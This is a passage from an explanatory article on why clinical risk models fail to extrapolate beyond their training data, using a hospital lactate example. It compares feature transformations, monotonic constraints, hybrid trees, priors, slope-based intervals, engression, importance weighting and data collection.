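Developers often take logarithms of blood values that have a few very high results. Here, doing so would give the woman a predicted 91% chance of survival. The cube fits the training range slightly better than the straight line, but at a lactate of 6 it predicts twice the true risk. Predictions from both wrong models have as much confidence attached to them as those from the correct one.

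Aguilar and colleagues found the same with neural networks. They trained a network on a sine wave between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. When its input was x, its average error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside, as a percentage of the average size of the true values. An identical network that received sin x and cos x instead had an error of 0.3% in both regions. The same change of input reduced TabPFN's error outside the range from 226.2% to 0.1%.

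Sine and cosine repeat, so every x outside the training range has the same pair of values as some x inside it. Using them as inputs turns extrapolation into interpolation, provided that the true function also repeats. One polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine wave inside the training range but diverges from it outside. If that polynomial were the true function, the network with sine and cosine inputs would be wrong by 99.8% there.

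Logarithms don't have this advantage, because a value above the training range is still above it after the transformation. The team also tested the functions x² and 4^(x−1) from the first section, training models on x between 1 and 2 and testing them up to 10. When the true function was x², a linear regression on the logarithms of x and the outcome had an error of 3.2%. A neural network with the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. TabPFN's error was 85.4%, and its predictions stayed within the range of the training outcomes. The right features therefore help only if the model also extends the trend in them correctly.

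A partly correct transformation can be worse than none. In tests on artificial repeating functions with four interacting features, transforming only some of the features correctly gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no transformation. In a related test, using a wave frequency that was wrong by 10% raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258, although it lowered the error inside the range.

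Developers can choose between transformations by testing them on cases just beyond the values used for training. In 300 trials with the sine wave, this method led to the right features every time, compared with 81% of the time for cross-validation. A hospital could do the same by training on its less extreme patients and testing on the most extreme ones. It would need enough extreme patients for the test, and its developers could only choose among transformations that somebody has thought of.

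### Constraints on direction

A monotonic constraint prevents the predicted risk from falling as a chosen feature rises when the other features stay the same. In a regression, developers forbid a negative coefficient for that feature. In boosted trees, the training algorithm rejects any split that gives patients with higher values of the feature a lower prediction, and it limits later splits so that they cannot reverse the order.

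Such a constraint would remove the dips that treatment causes. In an earlier example, the recorded risks at three increasing levels of a blood value were 19%, 27% and 20%, with the drop at the highest level occurring because staff treated all the sickest patients. If the three groups are equally large, the best-fitting curve that never falls has risks of 19%, 23.5% and 23.5%. The model no longer predicts a lower risk for the sickest patients than for the middle group, but it still predicts 23.5% for patients whose risk without treatment is 60%.

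The constraint also has to suit the measurement. Both high and low temperatures are dangerous, so a model required to increase the risk with temperature would underestimate the risk of hypothermia even if its training data included hypothermic patients. Developers can instead use two features, degrees above 37 °C and degrees below it, and prevent either from lowering the risk. With the earlier ward records, which contain no severe hypothermia, the coefficient for degrees below 37 °C would be zero. The man with a temperature of 30 °C would get a risk of about 5% instead of 0.02%, which is still far too low.

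Monotonic constraints do not stop a tree's predictions from going flat beyond the training range. The tree in the lactate example never lowers the risk as lactate rises, so it already satisfies the constraint, and it still predicts 7% at a lactate of 8. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) prove in *Engression* that two functions that never decrease can agree throughout the training range and differ by any amount beyond it. Even if the hospital knew the true curve perfectly up to a lactate of 4, it could conclude from the constraint only that the risk at 8 is at least 8.3%.

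### Trees that keep rising

Developers can fit a small regression in each leaf of a tree so that its prediction keeps changing beyond the training range. In the lactate example, the outermost leaf covers lactates from 3.5 to 4. A line through the true log-odds in that leaf has a slope of 0.75 and predicts a risk of 64% at a lactate of 8, compared with 7% for the ordinary tree.

With real outcomes, this prediction would be almost useless, because the 95% confidence interval at a lactate of 8 would run from about 0.1% to more than 99.9%. The leaf holds 1,000 patients, of whom about 70 died, and their lactates differ by at most 0.5 mmol/L, which is too narrow a range to estimate a slope well. This is why Andonovikj and colleagues warn about sloping leaves with few cases.

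A more stable method is to fit a regression to all the records first, then train trees on its residuals, the differences between its predictions and the outcomes. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu's regression-enhanced random forests use this method. Within the training range, the trees correct the regression where the true curve bends. Beyond the range, their correction is constant, so the predictions follow the regression's slope.

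In the lactate example, the straight line is too low by an average of 0.125 log-odds in the outermost leaf. Adding this correction at a lactate of 8 raises the predicted risk from 31% to 34%. The hybrid ranks the patient with a lactate of 8 above the one with 6, which the tree could not do, but it is hardly more accurate than the line. If the regression has learned a trend in the wrong direction, the trees will correct it only where there are records.

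Despite its name, the method in *Extrapolated Random Tree for Regression* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2023) makes trees more accurate only within the range of the training data. It averages the outcomes in smaller and smaller boxes around a new case, then estimates what the average would be in a box of size zero. This wouldn't help with the woman with a lactate of 8, because a small box around her would contain no past patients.

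### Mechanisms and prior knowledge

A known mechanism is the best reason to expect a trend to continue. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring gravity in a laboratory and using the result to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. They contrast this with applying the results of an adult drug trial to infants, where doctors understand only part of the mechanism.

Aguilar and colleagues tested Kepler's third law on real data. Under this law, the time a planet takes to orbit its star depends on fixed powers of its distance from the star and the star's mass. They fitted a linear regression to the logarithms of these quantities for 1,881 planets closer to their star than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun. On 481 more distant planets, its average error was 3.8%, compared with 79.0% for a neural network that received the original values. The regression estimated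 the two powers as 1.493 and −0.493, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5.

Knowing the mechanism can also show which distant cases a model can predict. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The training data determined the answer for 56.3% of the distant test cases, and a model that had recovered the exact rule correctly identified these cases. Neural network ensembles made wrong predictions for them with high confidence, while distance-based uncertainty measures rated them the least certain.

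Physiology offers some mechanisms of this kind. For example, the oxygen that reaches the tissues is roughly proportional to the product of blood flow, haemoglobin and oxygen saturation. If each falls to 70% of normal, the supply falls to about 34%. A developer could add this product as a feature to help the model detect a dangerous combination even if each value is within its training range. But the model would still have to learn from patient records how the risk of death depends on oxygen supply, and very sick patients may be missing from those records.

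When doctors know something about the risk but not enough for a formula, analysts can express that knowledge as a prior distribution. Suppose doctors believe that each mmol/L of lactate above 4 adds about 0.8 to the log-odds of death, and are 95% sure that the average increase is between 0.4 and 1.2. The estimated risk at a lactate of 8 is then 69%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 92%. Suppose another group expects the risk to level off and is 95% sure that the average change per mmol/L is between −0.4 and 0.4. Their estimate is 8.3%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 31%.

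More ward records would not bring the two groups closer together. The intervals reflect the doctors' beliefs, so analysts should show how the prediction changes with the prior, as the team in the transplant case did. If it changes a lot, hospital staff will know that the prediction depends on opinion.

### Limits from the slopes in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann replace the single prediction with an interval. In the simplest version of their assumption from the first section, the slope in any direction must stay between the lowest and highest slopes within the support. For a patient with a value x above the training range, the limits are

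lower limit = the highest value of f(x₀) + (lowest slope)·(x − x₀)

upper limit = the lowest value of f(x₀) + (highest slope)·(x − x₀)

where x₀ runs over all the training values and f is the curve inside the range. Inside the support, the two limits coincide with f, so the method leaves ordinary predictions unchanged. Other versions make the same assumption about the curvature or a higher derivative.

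If a doctor needs a single number, the midpoint of the interval minimises the worst-case squared error under the assumption. In the lactate example, the first section's limits on the slope gave a risk between 12% and 69% at a lactate of 8. The midpoint on the log-odds scale is 35%, far below the true 92%.

The result also depends on the scale. If analysts limit the slope of the probability instead of the log-odds, the interval runs from 9% to 33%. Both intervals come from the same curve and rule, so analysts have to decide which scale is more plausible before they look at the result.

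In practice, the slopes have to come from a fitted model. Pfister and Bühlmann's procedure takes any model's predictions for the training cases, uses a random forest to find groups of similar cases, and estimates the slopes within them. Even a forest's predictions outside the data can therefore be made to slope instead of staying flat. In simulations that satisfied the assumption, forests, neural networks and a kernel method predicted quite different values outside the data before the procedure was applied, but nearly the same values afterwards.

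A wide interval can also serve as a warning. The interval stays narrow when a patient has an unusual value of a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, whereas a simple measure of distance from the training data would flag that patient. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width by the typical size of the noise in the outcomes and advise caution when the result is above 1. In their simulations, they could accept the 75% or so of test cases with the lowest scores before errors rose sharply, compared with 50% when they ranked cases by distance to the nearest training case.

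They also tested the method on real data, predicting the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the size of its crown, and the age of an abalone (a type of shellfish) from its measurements. They held out one size range at a time and aimed for intervals that would contain 80% of the outcomes. Standard intervals contained fewer than 80% on some held-out ranges. The new intervals avoided this but were often wider than necessary.

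These results suggest the assumption held for trees and abalone, but nobody can check it for patients sicker than any in the records. With several features, the procedure handles only the version of the assumption that limits slopes, because estimating higher derivatives in many directions takes too much computation. It also cannot extrapolate to a new category, such as a diagnosis that no past patient had.

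### Learning from the spread of outcomes

Shen and Meinshausen use a different assumption, which concerns how chance affects the outcome. Regression models usually assume that it acts after the curve, so that

outcome = g(x) + noise

Their method, engression, instead assumes that it shifts the feature first:

outcome = g(x + noise)

Suppose length of stay depends on a patient's average lactate over the day, which can be up to 1.5 mmol/L above or below the single measurement in the records. Some patients with a measured lactate of 4 would have an average of 5.5, so their records contain information about length of stay at 5.5. An ordinary regression loses this information because it estimates only the average stay at each measured value. Engression instead trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes at each value of the feature.

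The main theorem requires g to be smooth and always rising or always falling. The noise must be symmetric, limited in size and independent of the feature. With unlimited data, engression then recovers g up to the highest training value plus the largest possible noise. In the example, this is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 mmol/L. To recover g up to a lactate of 8 mmol/L, the daily average would have to differ from the measurement by as much as 4 mmol/L. *Progression* (2024) notes that if the noise has no limit, the distribution of outcomes at a single value of x determines g everywhere.

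Shen and Meinshausen compared engression with other methods on 590 combinations of real data, variables and splits. Each test used one feature and held out either its high or its low values. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error was more than twice that of the best method in 3% of the tests. The same was true in 11% of tests for linear regression, 25% for an ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error and 28% for a forest.

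If noise is added to the curve's output, the theorem no longer applies. In a quadratic example of this kind with data at only two values of x, engression's fit approached a straight line as the sample grew. Shen and Meinshausen consider this a useful fallback, but the lactate example shows that a straight line can be very wrong.

Engression cannot help in the same way with predicting the risk of death, because its theory assumes a continuous outcome. Patients with the same lactate can have many different lengths of stay, but death is a yes-or-no outcome, so its distribution contains no information beyond the average risk. A hospital could try engression on length of stay or a later blood value, but could not expect it to recover a mortality curve.

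### Why weighting cannot fill a gap

If the new patients are sicker on average than those in the training data, developers can give past patients who resemble them more influence. The usual *importance weight* is

weight = (share of new patients with features x) / (share of training patients with features x)

For continuous features, this method uses densities instead of shares. It differs from the reweighting that Pias and colleagues tested, which gave more weight to every patient who died.

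With thin support, importance weighting works but relies on very few patients. Suppose one in 1,000 training patients has a lactate near 8, but one in five new patients does. Each of those training patients gets a weight of 200, so in a data set of 7,000, seven patients account for a fifth of the total weight. If no training patient has a lactate near 8, the formula divides by zero, and there is no patient to weight more heavily. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that predictions can then be arbitrarily wrong, even if the relationship between features and outcome is the same in both populations.

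Conformal prediction has the same limit. In its basic form, the method applies a model to held-out patients, measures the errors and makes each new interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. If new patients come from the same population as the held-out ones, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true outcome on average. The intervals can miss every patient in the sickest 1% and still meet this guarantee. For trees and abalone, conformal intervals were among the standard ones that contained too few outcomes.

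To apply the method to a different population, analysts give each held-out error an importance weight. As training cases similar to the new patient become rarer, the patient's own weight grows relative to the weights on those errors, and the interval eventually widens to include every possible outcome. A prediction of death, for example, would include both death and survival. Shen and Meinshausen note that where the training data have no cases, the weights become infinite and the correction cannot be used.

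### Collecting data on sick patients

New records reduce the uncertainty most at values where plausible curves predict different risks. In the first section, an analyst needed about 30,000 patients within the training range to choose between the true lactate curve and the straight line with 95% reliability. At a lactate of 5, the two curves give risks of 18% and 10%, so about 210 patients at that level would be enough. At 6, the risks are 40% and 15%, and about 35 would be enough.

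Patients near the edge of the training range are easier to find than those far beyond it, and their data improve predictions further out. If the hospital knew the true curve up to a lactate of 6 instead of 4, Pfister and Bühlmann's limits on the slope would put the risk of death at a lactate of 8 between 45% and 88%, instead of 12% and 69%. The true risk of 92% is still outside that range, so the hospital would eventually need data from patients with a lactate of about 8. With 50 of them, it could estimate the death rate at that level to within about 8 percentage points without assuming anything about the curve.

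The hospital has to keep the information that makes these patients' records useful, including unclipped values, early deaths and which treatment each patient received. Otherwise, the new records will have the same errors as the old ones.

Pooling records from several hospitals can extend the training range when some of them treat kinds of patients that the others do not. If ten hospitals all send patients to intensive care once their lactate passes 4, combining their ward records gives a dataset of 70,000 patients but does not extend the range. Adding records from one intensive care unit would extend it. Pooling records from similar hospitals can still help when each has only a few patients of a certain kind. If each of the ten hospitals has 10 patients with very high sodium, the combined dataset has 100.

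But if all the extreme patients come from one hospital, a model cannot separate the effect of a high lactate from the effect of that hospital's treatments or laboratory. The pooled data should also include that hospital's patients with moderate values, so analysts can compare them with similar patients elsewhere, as with the ward and intensive care patients in the earlier section.

Differences in measurement can make predictions less accurate even when the patients are similar. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise cancer in lymph node slides from three hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.998 on slides from those hospitals but only 0.754 on slides from another hospital that stained its tissue differently. After the team converted all the images to a common set of stain colours, the AUROC at the other hospital rose to 0.984 with no additional slides.
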